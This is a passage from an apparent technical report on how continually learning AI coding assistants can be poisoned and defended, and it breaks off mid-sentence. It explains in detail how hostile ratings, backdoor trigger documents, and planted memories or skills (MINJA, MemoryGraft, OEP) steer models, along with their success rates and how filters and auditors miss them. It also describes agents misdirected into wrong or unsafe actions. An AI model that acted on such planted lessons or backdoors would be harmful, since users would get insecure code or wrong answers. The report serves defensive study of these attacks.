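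In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the model new questions without the attacker's prompts.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented creatures | Rose from 5% to 65% | No effect, even with 2,000 hostile examples |
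| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No effect, even with 2,000 hostile examples |
| An insecure way to call a web service | Rose to 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge changed little, so checking for a drop in overall ability would not have revealed the attack. Adding honest data did little to weaken it. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to counteract them.

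The free-form answers are a better guide to what users would see than the two-option questions, and they support a narrower conclusion. In a preliminary test, 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000 produced false content in only 16% of free-form answers. Making the model prefer an insecure habit it already knew was much easier than planting a new fact, which is the more worrying result for a coding assistant.

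The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the false answer appeared in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of free-form answers. These figures are much lower than 65%, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable to those under KTO.

Of the poisoning experiments, this one gives the attacker abilities closest to those of an attacker on the coding assistant, but it did not test live learning. The researchers trained small models offline, in a single round, with no commercial safeguards. Their ordinary feedback probably contained nothing about the invented creatures, so no honest feedback contradicted the attacker's. Someone giving the coding assistant false feedback about a popular library would face many honest ratings, though perhaps none if the library were obscure.

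One person could submit 200 ratings. Sending them all in one five-hour update cycle would mean 40 an hour, which would look odd for a human, but spreading them over the 33 updates in a week would mean about six per update.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common expectation that poisoning becomes harder as models grow, because the honest data grows too. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour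 was producing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A trigger phrase is an extreme case of the 50-against-80 example. If honest documents never contain the phrase, the attacker supplies all the evidence about what should follow it, and adding honest text on other subjects doesn't change that. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share, though the experiments don't prove it.

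Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training that more closely resembles learning from deployment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

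The number 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour, so it is not a general safety limit, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The attacker also wrote whole training documents, including the model's side of the exchange in the fine-tuning tests. A user who can only rate replies cannot do this. The coding assistant would be closer to this setting if it were trained on full sessions, including the users' own words. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally do afterwards.

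### Poisoning one stage of a sequence

Ordinary training includes clean examples of every kind throughout. A continual learner may train on one task at a time, so for a while only the poisoned task's data updates the weights. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks.

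They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into five tasks of two classes each. In the third task they blurred every picture of one class and left the other class sharp, without changing any labels. The network could then tell the two classes apart by blur, without learning as much about what the objects looked like. The figures show accuracy after all five tasks, without and with the poisoning.

| How the network trained | Tasks before the poisoned one | Tasks after it |
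|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
| One task at a time, no stored examples | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| One task at a time, with 2,000 stored examples | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% |

The network in the second row used Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the updated network's answers close to the old network's. After training on one bad task, it still lost 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Stored examples prevented this damage to other tasks, because training on the bad task also included good pictures from earlier tasks. But in this test the attacker could reach only one task, so everything stored before the attack was certain to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues call that guarantee unrealistic. The coding assistant's replay buffer would hold whatever its users had sent, including any hostile examples.

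The operator might not notice the damage in time. An operator with no separate source of clean data usually sets aside part of the new data as a test. If the attacker has altered all the new data, the test pictures are blurred too, and accuracy on them looks acceptable.

The attack worked well only when it altered nearly all the data it targeted. In similar experiments with a 100-class collection, altering 80% of the pictures in the affected classes did much less harm than altering all of them. This is compatible with the finding that a small, fixed number of documents is enough, because the two attacks differ in how much honest data counteracts them. An unused trigger phrase doesn't appear in honest documents, so none of them weaken its effect, whereas every sharp picture weakens the link between a class and blur. In deployment, the number of hostile examples is therefore likely to matter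 most when there is no honest feedback to counteract them. When there is, their share of all examples is likely to matter most.

Of the three poisoning experiments, this one resembles the coding assistant least. It used small image classifiers, clear task boundaries and 200 passes over each task. The assistant's five-hour update draws on thousands of projects, so no single user supplies all the feedback. The closest equivalent to the experiment would be an adapter for one company, or a new framework whose first users all come from the same place. Cursor is exploring models tailored to particular organisations, where a smaller group would supply the feedback.

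### What corrupted rewards cost in theory

Theorists study corrupted feedback through bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round a learner picks one of *K* options and sees a reward between 0 and 1. Each option has an average honest reward that the learner doesn't know. Regret is the total reward lost by not always picking the best option:

Regret = the sum over all rounds of (best average − average of the chosen option)

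An attacker may change the rewards the learner sees. The total change, *C*, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change made in each. If a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, *C* is the number of rounds in which the attacker flips a rating.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced this model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* and explained why standard methods fail in it. Suppose an assistant has two ways to fix a common bug. Honest users approve the safe way 80% of the time and the quick way 60% of the time. A crude learner tries each way 20 times, then always uses the one with more approvals. On average, the safe way would get 16 approvals and the quick way 12. If an attacker turns five approvals of the safe way into disapprovals, its total falls to 11 and the learner settles on the quick way. Over the next million choices, those five false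 ratings lead to about 200,000 fewer approvals from honest users. Real algorithms collect more evidence before dropping an option, but early corruption can make them drop the better one in the same way.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed a learner that never drops an option for good. It works in stages of increasing length. In each stage it tries the options that look worse less often, and it judges them only by results from the stage just before, so old corruption loses its hold. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its regret over *T* rounds is at most a constant times

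*KC* + the sum over the worse options of (log *T* / Δ) × log((*K*/*δ*) log *T*)

where Δ is the gap between the best option's average and that option's. In the bug-fixing example, *K* is 2, Δ is 0.2 and *T* is a million. With *δ* at 0.05, the second term is about 436. Fifty flipped ratings add 2 × 50 = 100, and a hundred add 200. The guaranteed limit rises in a straight line with the number of false ratings, and the part that comes from corruption does not depend on how many honest ratings surround them.

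The constant is large, so these numbers illustrate how regret grows but don't predict its size. With these settings, the learner's first stage alone takes about 18,000 choices, half of them the worse option, and adds about 1,800 to regret. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any learner whose regret grows as slowly as possible on honest data must, in some cases, incur regret proportional to the corruption.

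User feedback often consists of comparisons instead of scores. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, analysed a learner that shows two options and asks which is better, while an attacker flips up to *C* of the answers. Leaving out logarithms, regret grows as

(*d*√*T* + *dC*) / *κ*

where *d* is the number of features that describe each option, and a small *κ* means that preferences can reveal little about differences in quality. The dependence on *C* is again a straight line. The result assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features, which is far simpler than a language model.

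These theorems also measure success against honest feedback. If most honest users prefer insecure code because it is shorter, a learner that gives them insecure code has zero regret. The theory covers hostile ratings reasonably well, but not the reward faults at Cursor.

### Why a sequence of updates helps an attacker

An attacker can submit a few ratings to the coding assistant, then question the next version five hours later to see whether its answers have changed. Depending on the result, the attacker can continue or still have time to try another topic.

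The theorems cover some kinds of hostile feedback. In Gupta and colleagues' work, the attacker sees the learner's past choices but must decide how to corrupt the feedback before seeing the next choice. In Di and colleagues' work, the attacker sees both options and the honest answer before deciding whether to flip that answer. A hostile user of the coding assistant is closer to the second attacker, because people read a reply before they rate it.

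An attacker can also time an attack for when the assistant has little honest feedback. Just after a new library appears, a few dozen ratings can determine how the assistant first uses it. A year later, the same ratings might have little effect among thousands of others.

Each successful update can make the attack easier to repeat. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the model must sometimes produce the bad answer before anyone can approve it. An update that makes the answer more common gives the attacker more chances to approve it and shows it more often to honest users, some of whom will accept it. Suppose the assistant suggests an insecure setting 5% of the time and each update multiplies the odds by 1.2. The suggestion would reach 50% after about 16 updates, or a little over three days. The figure of 1.2 is invented, and honest complaints could push the odds back down. An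 experiment with a single round of training cannot measure how the odds grow over repeated updates or how much complaints reduce them.

Further training on clean data can also weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues trained backdoored models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had stopped adding poison by then, but an attacker who still has an account can check whether the effect is fading and send more ratings when it does.

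## How false records persist in memories and skills

Later training can weaken a false lesson in the shared adapter, but a false note in a memory or skill stays the same until a person or program changes it. An attacker can plant such a note without casting a vote or waiting for a training run, sometimes just by getting the agent to read a malicious document.

Suppose an engineer asks the coding assistant to try out an open-source library. A stranger has added a line to the library's documentation suggesting that its users normally turn off certificate checks, which confirm that a program has reached the right server. When the assistant summarises the session, it notes that this engineer turns the checks off. Five weeks later, she asks for a program that sends customers' payments to a bank. The assistant searches its saved notes about her for network connections, finds that note and writes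 code that skips the checks, which could send the payments to an impostor. She never saw the line in the documentation, and the payment program doesn't use the library.

*Hidden in Memory* describes an attack it calls sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. The fact can go unused at first and then resurface in several later conversations.

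### Why checking the prompt comes too late

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes an agent's memory with two equations. Let *M*ₜ be the memory after session *t*, *x*ₜ the user's request, and *τ*ₜ everything that happened in the session, including what the agent read. Then

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *U* is however the software updates the memory, *ρ* is its search, and *c*ₜ is what the search retrieves for the new request. The benchmark's attacker alters text the agent reads in one session, but can't change users' requests or anything that tools return later. The altered text is part of *τ*, so it can enter *M* and influence every later session.

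By the fifth week, the engineer's request is honest and the documentation is no longer in the session, so a filter that checks only the request will find nothing wrong. A filter that also checks the retrieved notes will find a short preference in the assistant's own words. Even if it blocks the task, the note stays in memory and will be retrieved again for the next similar request. Cleaning up also means tracing any records derived from the note.

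*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that filters designed for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also reports that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more openings.

The delay makes testing harder. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, break the chance that a false lesson spoils a task into four factors:

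P(failure) ≈ P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(applied) × P(wrong for this task)

Suppose the assistant has stored the false note, retrieves it for 4% of the engineer's tasks and follows it in half of those, failing the task each time. The note then causes failures on 2% of tasks, so a tester who tries 50 typical tasks has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no such failure.

Researchers at the universities of Regina and Calgary studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers explains in the technology magazine Stuff that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps and become apparent only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they developed, so a fading warning sign doesn't mean that an attack has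 failed. The article gives good reason to test whole sequences of sessions, but it doesn't name the models or give success rates, so it doesn't show how often step-by-step testing fails.

### Three attacks compared

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary requests. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a document to plant fake records of past successes. Wang and colleagues' attack, Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP), gets an agent to draw an overly broad rule from particular cases.

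| | MINJA | MemoryGraft | OEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Ordinary requests to an agent whose users share a memory | A document whose code the agent will run | Ordinary messages to an agent that turns experience into shared rules |
| What the agent stores | A normal-looking request with misdirected reasoning | Unsafe procedures presented as past successes | A broad rule that the agent wrote itself |
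| Models | Mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and four others |
| Main result | 98.2% of attempts stored, and 76.8% of later target requests misdirected | 47.9% of retrieved records were poisoned | 52% to 72% of later tasks affected with GPT-4o |

The results in the last row are not directly comparable because MemoryGraft's figure covers only retrieval, whereas MINJA's second figure and OEP's include what the agent did with the record. When Wang and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same maths questions, the success rates were closer, at 69% for MINJA, 53% for MemoryGraft and 59% for OEP.

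### MINJA and the records around it

MINJA's targets included an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker asks about one patient in a way that leads the agent to look up another. The agent saves its mistaken reasoning as an example, and over several requests the attacker removes the misleading wording until the saved question looks ordinary. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example and again looks up the wrong patient.

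Dong and colleagues submitted 10 or 15 attack requests mixed with 30 or 50 harmless ones for each pair of patients, products or other items. The attack's success rate ranged from 57% on one set of patient records to 99% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o. In the hospital and shopping tests, performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points on average.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack under what they considered more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They quote MINJA's original rates as over 95% for storage and 70% for attack success, and object that the original tests began with little or nothing in memory. Before their own attack, they added six legitimate records to memory, including two about the targeted patient.

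| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per request | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With six honest records and three retrieved per request, the Llama agent accepted nearly all of the false records but never acted on them. When it retrieved more records, the false ones could again influence its actions.

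The data from Sunil and colleagues doesn't establish their inference that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. A search returns only the few closest records, so honest records help only if they are closer to the doctor's question than the attacker's are. Two of the six records in their test concerned the targeted patient. A million records about other people might do little to protect a patient whom only the attacker has asked about.

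Dong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They raised the number of harmless requests, none of which mentioned the target, from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of patient records, but only from 96% to 89% on another and from 99% to 98% in the shopping test. The researchers suggest that questions in the first set are short and similar, so honest questions about other patients can crowd out the attacker's.

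The January 2026 study also tested only one pair of patients, with two or four attacking requests instead of 15. It is good evidence that MINJA's reported rates do not apply to every memory, but it does little to show that a large memory is safe.

More importantly, MINJA works only if users share a memory, as does the extraction attack MEXTRA. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of sharing, but that setting covers only training. In the coding assistant, an attacker would again mainly target the shared skills, unless they had taken over the victim's account.

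#### Filters at the entrance

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests. With an instruction written for the hospital agent, it flagged 131 of 135 attacks on that agent for one set of records, but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it flagged 123 of the hospital attacks and 53 of the shopping attacks, but also 34 of 50 harmless hospital requests.

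Sunil and colleagues instead gave each candidate record a trust score and used the scores to filter records. When GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent gained no new memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 records with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. A second check at retrieval would have removed none of these, because it relied on the same scores.

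Many real memory systems unintentionally do some filtering, because they extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them instead of storing the original text. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that agents store text directly, and presents an attack designed to survive the rewriting. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Zombie Agents, an attack that uses web pages and had to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it.

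A benchmark also called *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Material from tools and other agents caused more corruption than direct user input did. A coding assistant takes in a lot of this material because it reads documentation, error messages and other people's code.

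### What MemoryGraft measured

MemoryGraft plants its records through documentation. The attacker's file looks like ordinary project notes but contains code that builds a store of 110 past "experiences". One hundred are sensible, and ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, but are labeled with terms like "validated" and "safe". The agent, a data-analysis program called DataInterpreter, runs the code and keeps the store for later sessions.

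Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary data-analysis requests. It retrieved 48 records, 23 of them from the unsafe ten. Those ten made up 9% of the store but 48% of the retrievals. One reason is that the agent searches both by shared words and by similar meaning, and retrieves records that rank high in either search.

The paper says the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but it reports measuring only retrieval, not how often the agent skipped a check. The attack also depends on an agent that runs code found in documents and lets that code write to long-term memory, which a careful operator would forbid. Srivastava and He describe their design as close to a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the system's internals, because their attacker knows which files the agent will read and run.

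One proposed defense is for the agent to sign each record of a task it has completed and ignore records without a valid signature. This could stop fake records of success that come from a document. It would do little against MINJA or OEP, because in those attacks the agent itself writes the bad record and would sign it.

### Correct lessons that do harm elsewhere

Suppose a coding assistant correctly notes that retrying a failed payment is safe at one company, whose payment service recognises repeated requests and ignores them. Another company's service treats every request as new, so retrying could charge a customer twice. If the assistant turns the note into a shared skill that recommends retrying failed payments, the skill could harm the second company. Checking the original note for accuracy would not prevent this, because the note is true of the first company's service.

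OEP exploits this step from a particular case to a general rule. Each case the attacker submits contains an unusual problem, a solution that works for it, and a disaster that supposedly follows from doing anything else. The agent reviews the cases like any other experience and writes a rule for future tasks. Wang and colleagues used ten cases in each subject, eight about failures and two about successes.

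A GPT-4o agent that had learned from honest experience answered 93% of maths questions and 86% of medical questions correctly. After OEP, its accuracy fell to 39% in maths and 45% in medicine. In tests with software tools, the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.8. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using a skill that rewrites itself from experience. Accuracy fell from 99% to 29% in maths and from 93% to 69% in medicine. The attack on tool use with GPT-4o still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further harmless requests.

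GPT-4o-mini was less vulnerable than GPT-4o, with about 30% of its tasks affected in each subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow their own rules more faithfully. But GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o on the medical questions, so more capable models aren't always harmed more.

#### Why an auditor misses it

Wang and colleagues had a language model audit both the user's messages and the stored memories. This auditor cut the attacks' success rate on the maths questions to 15% for MINJA and 5% for MemoryGraft, but only to 40% for OEP. Its instructions covered malicious commands, faulty logic, and rules that apply only to unusual cases but are presented as general principles, which is what OEP produces. The auditor still missed many of these rules, perhaps because judging how far a rule applies requires knowing about cases that are not in the text.

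A better check is to try the rule on other cases. OEP's success rate fell to between 27% and 46%, depending on the subject, when the agent looked up a wider range of examples before saving a rule. It fell to between 21% and 31% when several models debated the rule first. These rates are still too high to rely on either check alone.

#### How correct the lessons were

The claim that OEP's cases are correct where they arose needs some qualification. In one medical example, the test results clearly point to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but the recorded answer is Crohn's disease. The case rightly corrects the diagnosis to ulcerative colitis, but its explanation, that the error came from failing to consider the most dangerous possibility, is misleading because the test results alone settle the diagnosis. From such cases the agent concluded that it should always favour the most severe diagnosis,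 and it later chose dengue fever for a patient with chikungunya.

In the tool-use example, the attacker invents a hurricane that strands a traveller whose agent hadn't checked the weather. The agent then checks the forecast before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. Wang and colleagues count this unnecessary step as a successful attack, though many travellers wouldn't mind it. The maths and medical results are therefore better evidence of serious harm than the 72% for tool use.

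The attack succeeded mostly because of the reported disasters. When Wang and colleagues submitted only problems and solutions, the success rate fell to between 10% and 18%. An operator could therefore ask for a log or other evidence that a reported disaster happened, which is a separate check from whether the solution works.

OEP also had little effect when the attacker's cases were a small share of those the agent reviewed together, and its success rose steeply as that share approached 100%. As with hostile ratings, the attacker's share of the cases on a single topic matters most. If the coding assistant writes a skill for an obscure library from the only 12 sessions that mention it, and ten of those are hostile, the attacker has supplied 83% of the evidence.

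The attack can work even if the agent doesn't write a rule. It succeeded 34% to 65% of the time when the agent reread the old cases, compared with 52% to 72% when the agent summarised them first. Keeping only the original records would therefore have reduced the problem but not solved it.

#### The same failure in other settings

A security system that learns can overgeneralise from real attacks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that observes a real attack and writes a policy against it. The policy keeps blocking that attack but also causes lasting failures in the agent's normal service. The attacker never edits the stored policy, because the defence writes it through its normal learning process.

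Agents can also apply notes about a user's personality too broadly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven frontier models on 105 scenarios and found that stored traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, affected how agents used tools even when the traits were irrelevant. For example, an engineer's preference for short answers is not a request for the assistant to run fewer tests. The summaries that models write for themselves can also cause concern, and OpenAI made a disclosure about them in September 2026.

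### Attempts on real products

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026), which examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many websites hid these prompts behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

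All 31 companies were real businesses, not criminal groups. They worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were already available, and their makers advertised them as a way to raise a company's profile in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effects. Its report doesn't establish how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any user later received a biased recommendation. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report's example of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

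Microsoft nevertheless suggests that the technique is "already widespread". In TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, experts said in November 2026 that attackers did not yet use memory poisoning widely, though it remained a significant threat to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The accounts differ partly because Microsoft describes companies that want better publicity, which are not attackers in the usual sense and can use the method openly enough for researchers to find their links.

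The cautious view fits the evidence better. Fifty prompts in 60 days is a small number compared with all the email Microsoft can observe, and the report gives no total. Microsoft and Forcepoint, the security company that TechRadar quotes, also sell protection against such threats. But the lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since someone who receives a slightly biased recommendation months after clicking a button has little reason to suspect the button.

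The promotional cases may be the most realistic warning for the coding assistant. A developer who wants more downloads for their software library has much the same motive as those 31 companies, and the assistant already reads the library's documentation.

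## Checking data and updates before they take effect

An update gate is a check that new data or a new version must pass before it takes effect. It could stop a library's developer from promoting the library by getting the coding assistant to accept a line of documentation as a lesson and act on it weeks later. Few published memory systems have such a gate. In an ordinary memory database, whatever the agent writes takes effect at once. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate". Of the 435 works they surveyed, only 87 address validation, and most of those only filter search results.

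### When data arrives

The first step is to record where each item came from: the account, session, time and channel. The channel matters most, meaning whether the user typed the text, a tool returned it, or the agent read it on a web page. The software has to record this when the item arrives, because once the agent has rewritten a stranger's sentence as "this engineer turns certificate checks off", the wording no longer shows where it came from.

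The second job is to limit how much each account can contribute on one topic. In the earlier example of the logging library, 50 hostile ratings were enough to outvote a correct majority of 64 to 16. If each account may contribute only two ratings per topic each week, an attacker with one account adds two votes and the safe method wins 64 to 18. The attacker would need 25 accounts to do the same damage in a week, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. An operator could treat accounts on the same network as one, but then all the honest engineers at a company might have to share two votes.

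The system should quarantine lessons that would affect other people until they are confirmed, storing them without retrieving them or training on them. Confirmation might be a program that runs, a log showing that a reported disaster happened, or the same finding from an unconnected team. Many similar reports are much weaker evidence, since they may all come from one web page.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a stricter test for lessons that are true in one place and harmful in another. It scores each candidate lesson on tasks where it should help, and separately on probes designed to make it fail. A probe counts against the lesson if applying the lesson lowers the score by more than a set amount. The system draws the final probes only after fixing the list of candidates, so it can't tailor a lesson to them. For the skill that recommends retrying failed payments, a good probe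 would be a payment service that treats every request as new.

### Tying authority to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) restricts what an agent may do with a memory according to where it came from. A monitoring program outside the model labels each memory by the channel it arrived through and ignores any claims in the text about itself. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, and outside material can't support an action. Anything made from several records takes the label of the least trusted one, so summarising a web page or passing it through a trusted tool doesn't make its content more trusted.

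Outside information is sometimes right, so agents need a way to use it. Suppose an agent finds a supplier's new bank details in an email. It may pay that account if two independent trusted sources confirm the details, or if the user approves that exact payment. Extra copies of the email do not count as confirmation. The user's approval works once and becomes void if the details change.

Louck tested this design on eight models from six companies. The attacks tried to make an agent pay someone, change a setting or send data. Some planted a malicious instruction directly, and others disguised its origin through a summary, a trusted tool or a fake consensus.

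| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which record led to which | 0% | 47% |
| Authority tied to origin | 0% | 0% |

All four conditions allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The attack success rates of zero come from 192 trials per attack type, so the true rates could be as high as about 2%. Louck's design also stopped four published attacks, including MemoryGraft, in all 1,152 trials, while the attacks succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent. Without the route for confirming outside information, task success fell from 96% to 77%.

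The tracing result shows that lineage, a record of which data produced which memory, can be an unreliable defence. The version tested had to work out those links afterwards, and it trusted memories it couldn't trace. A stricter version that distrusted those memories stopped the attacks hidden in summaries. However, it still let through 74% of the attacks that came back through a trusted tool, and it also blocked legitimate work of unclear origin.

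The design depends on correct trust labels, so a compromised tool that is labeled trusted remains dangerous. The coding assistant also has a more ordinary gap, because the design blocks harmful actions but lets untrusted notes influence answers. If a note leads the assistant to write a payment program without certificate checks, the design would apparently treat the program as text in an answer and let it through. To prevent this, the operator would have to count edits to security settings as actions. Engineers would then see more approval requests, and people who see many of them tend to click "always allow".

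### Rules that have to earn trust

A quarantine also needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an agent's actions. The underlying guardrail never changes. When users report wrong decisions, a language model turns the reports into general written rules, and the software counts the cases that support each rule (*s*) and those that contradict it (*c*).

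LiSA then takes a deliberately low estimate of the rule's accuracy from the bottom end of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is after *s* supporting cases and *c* contradictions. If the estimate is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, a rule with no contradictions scores 22% after one supporting case, 76% after ten and 94% after fifty. LiSA uses a rule only when its estimate clears a threshold, which the operator can set higher for rules that allow things than for rules that refuse them.

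General rules go wrong near boundaries, so when similar cases have received conflicting reports, LiSA writes narrower rules for each side and shows them to the model with their counts.

In simulated deployments on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, a small guardrail model started with an average F1 score of 0.818, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
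|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank, which reuses lessons without a threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The threshold accounts for most of the difference when some reports are wrong. With 20% of the reports wrong, LiSA scored 0.854 when Kim and colleagues removed the threshold and 0.883 when they used one based on plain accuracy, which is the same for one success in one attempt as for fifty in fifty.

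These errors were random flips, which partly cancel out. Hostile users' reports all shift the estimate in the same direction, and ten coordinated reports can raise a rule's estimate to 76% as easily as ten honest ones. An operator should therefore count independent accounts instead of reports. The narrow rules also bypass the threshold, so someone who creates conflicting reports in one area might get a rule shown to the model early. The experiments did not include such an attacker.

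### During training

The shared adapter has no labels on individual lessons, so the operator has to limit each contribution while training combines them. Suppose ten users' sessions each produce a change to one weight. Nine of the changes are +0.1, and the tenth, from an attacker, is +10. The plain average is 1.09, almost all of it due to the attacker. Clipping every contribution to a maximum of 1 lowers the average to 0.19. The median is 0.1, the same as it would be without the attacker, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

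Robust aggregation methods, such as medians and trimming, work well against contributions that look extreme, but they can miss fifty accounts that each send a few plausible ratings. The median can also cancel out updates from a minority of users. If 130 of 5,000 users work with a certain library, the other 4,870 contribute almost no change to the weights that concern it, so the median change is close to zero. The adapter then learns almost nothing about that library, even from the 130 who use it. Clipping each user's total contribution is the safer default, with medians or trimming reserved for groups of users who do similar work.

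Differential privacy helps here as well, because the guarantee that hides one user's data also limits how much that user can influence the update. If *k* accounts act together, they can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(*kε*), ignoring the tiny *δ*. With 50 accounts and *ε* = 0.01 per update, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If honest data alone would give the new adapter a 2% chance of recommending an insecure setting, those accounts can raise it to at most 3.3%, whatever data they send.

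The limit weakens quickly as attackers use more accounts or take part in more updates. For 500 accounts, the factor is 148. For 50 accounts that take part in all 33 updates in a week, simple addition gives an *ε* of 16.5 and a factor in the millions. Restricting each account to one update a week would keep the weekly factor for those 50 accounts at 1.65. These figures hold only if the privacy guarantee covers each user rather than each rating. The limit applies equally to 50 honest experts who know something other users don't.

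### Fixed tests

Each candidate adapter should next be run through a fixed set of tests that is never used for training. The set should cover older skills, requests the assistant ought to refuse, and security habits such as checking certificates, with separate scores for less common libraries. Overall ability is the least informative measure, since the poisoning experiments described earlier mostly left it unchanged. No fixed set will find a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger phrase.

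A rule like Cursor's, which blocks only significant regressions, protects users less when the tests are small. If an update raised the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, a comparison with 1,000 cases per version would detect the increase only about 17% of the time, so the update would usually go through. A better rule is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin.

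### Releasing to a few users first

Real users do things that testers didn't think of, so the operator should expose a small share of them to the new version before everyone gets it. The number of interactions needed in each group is

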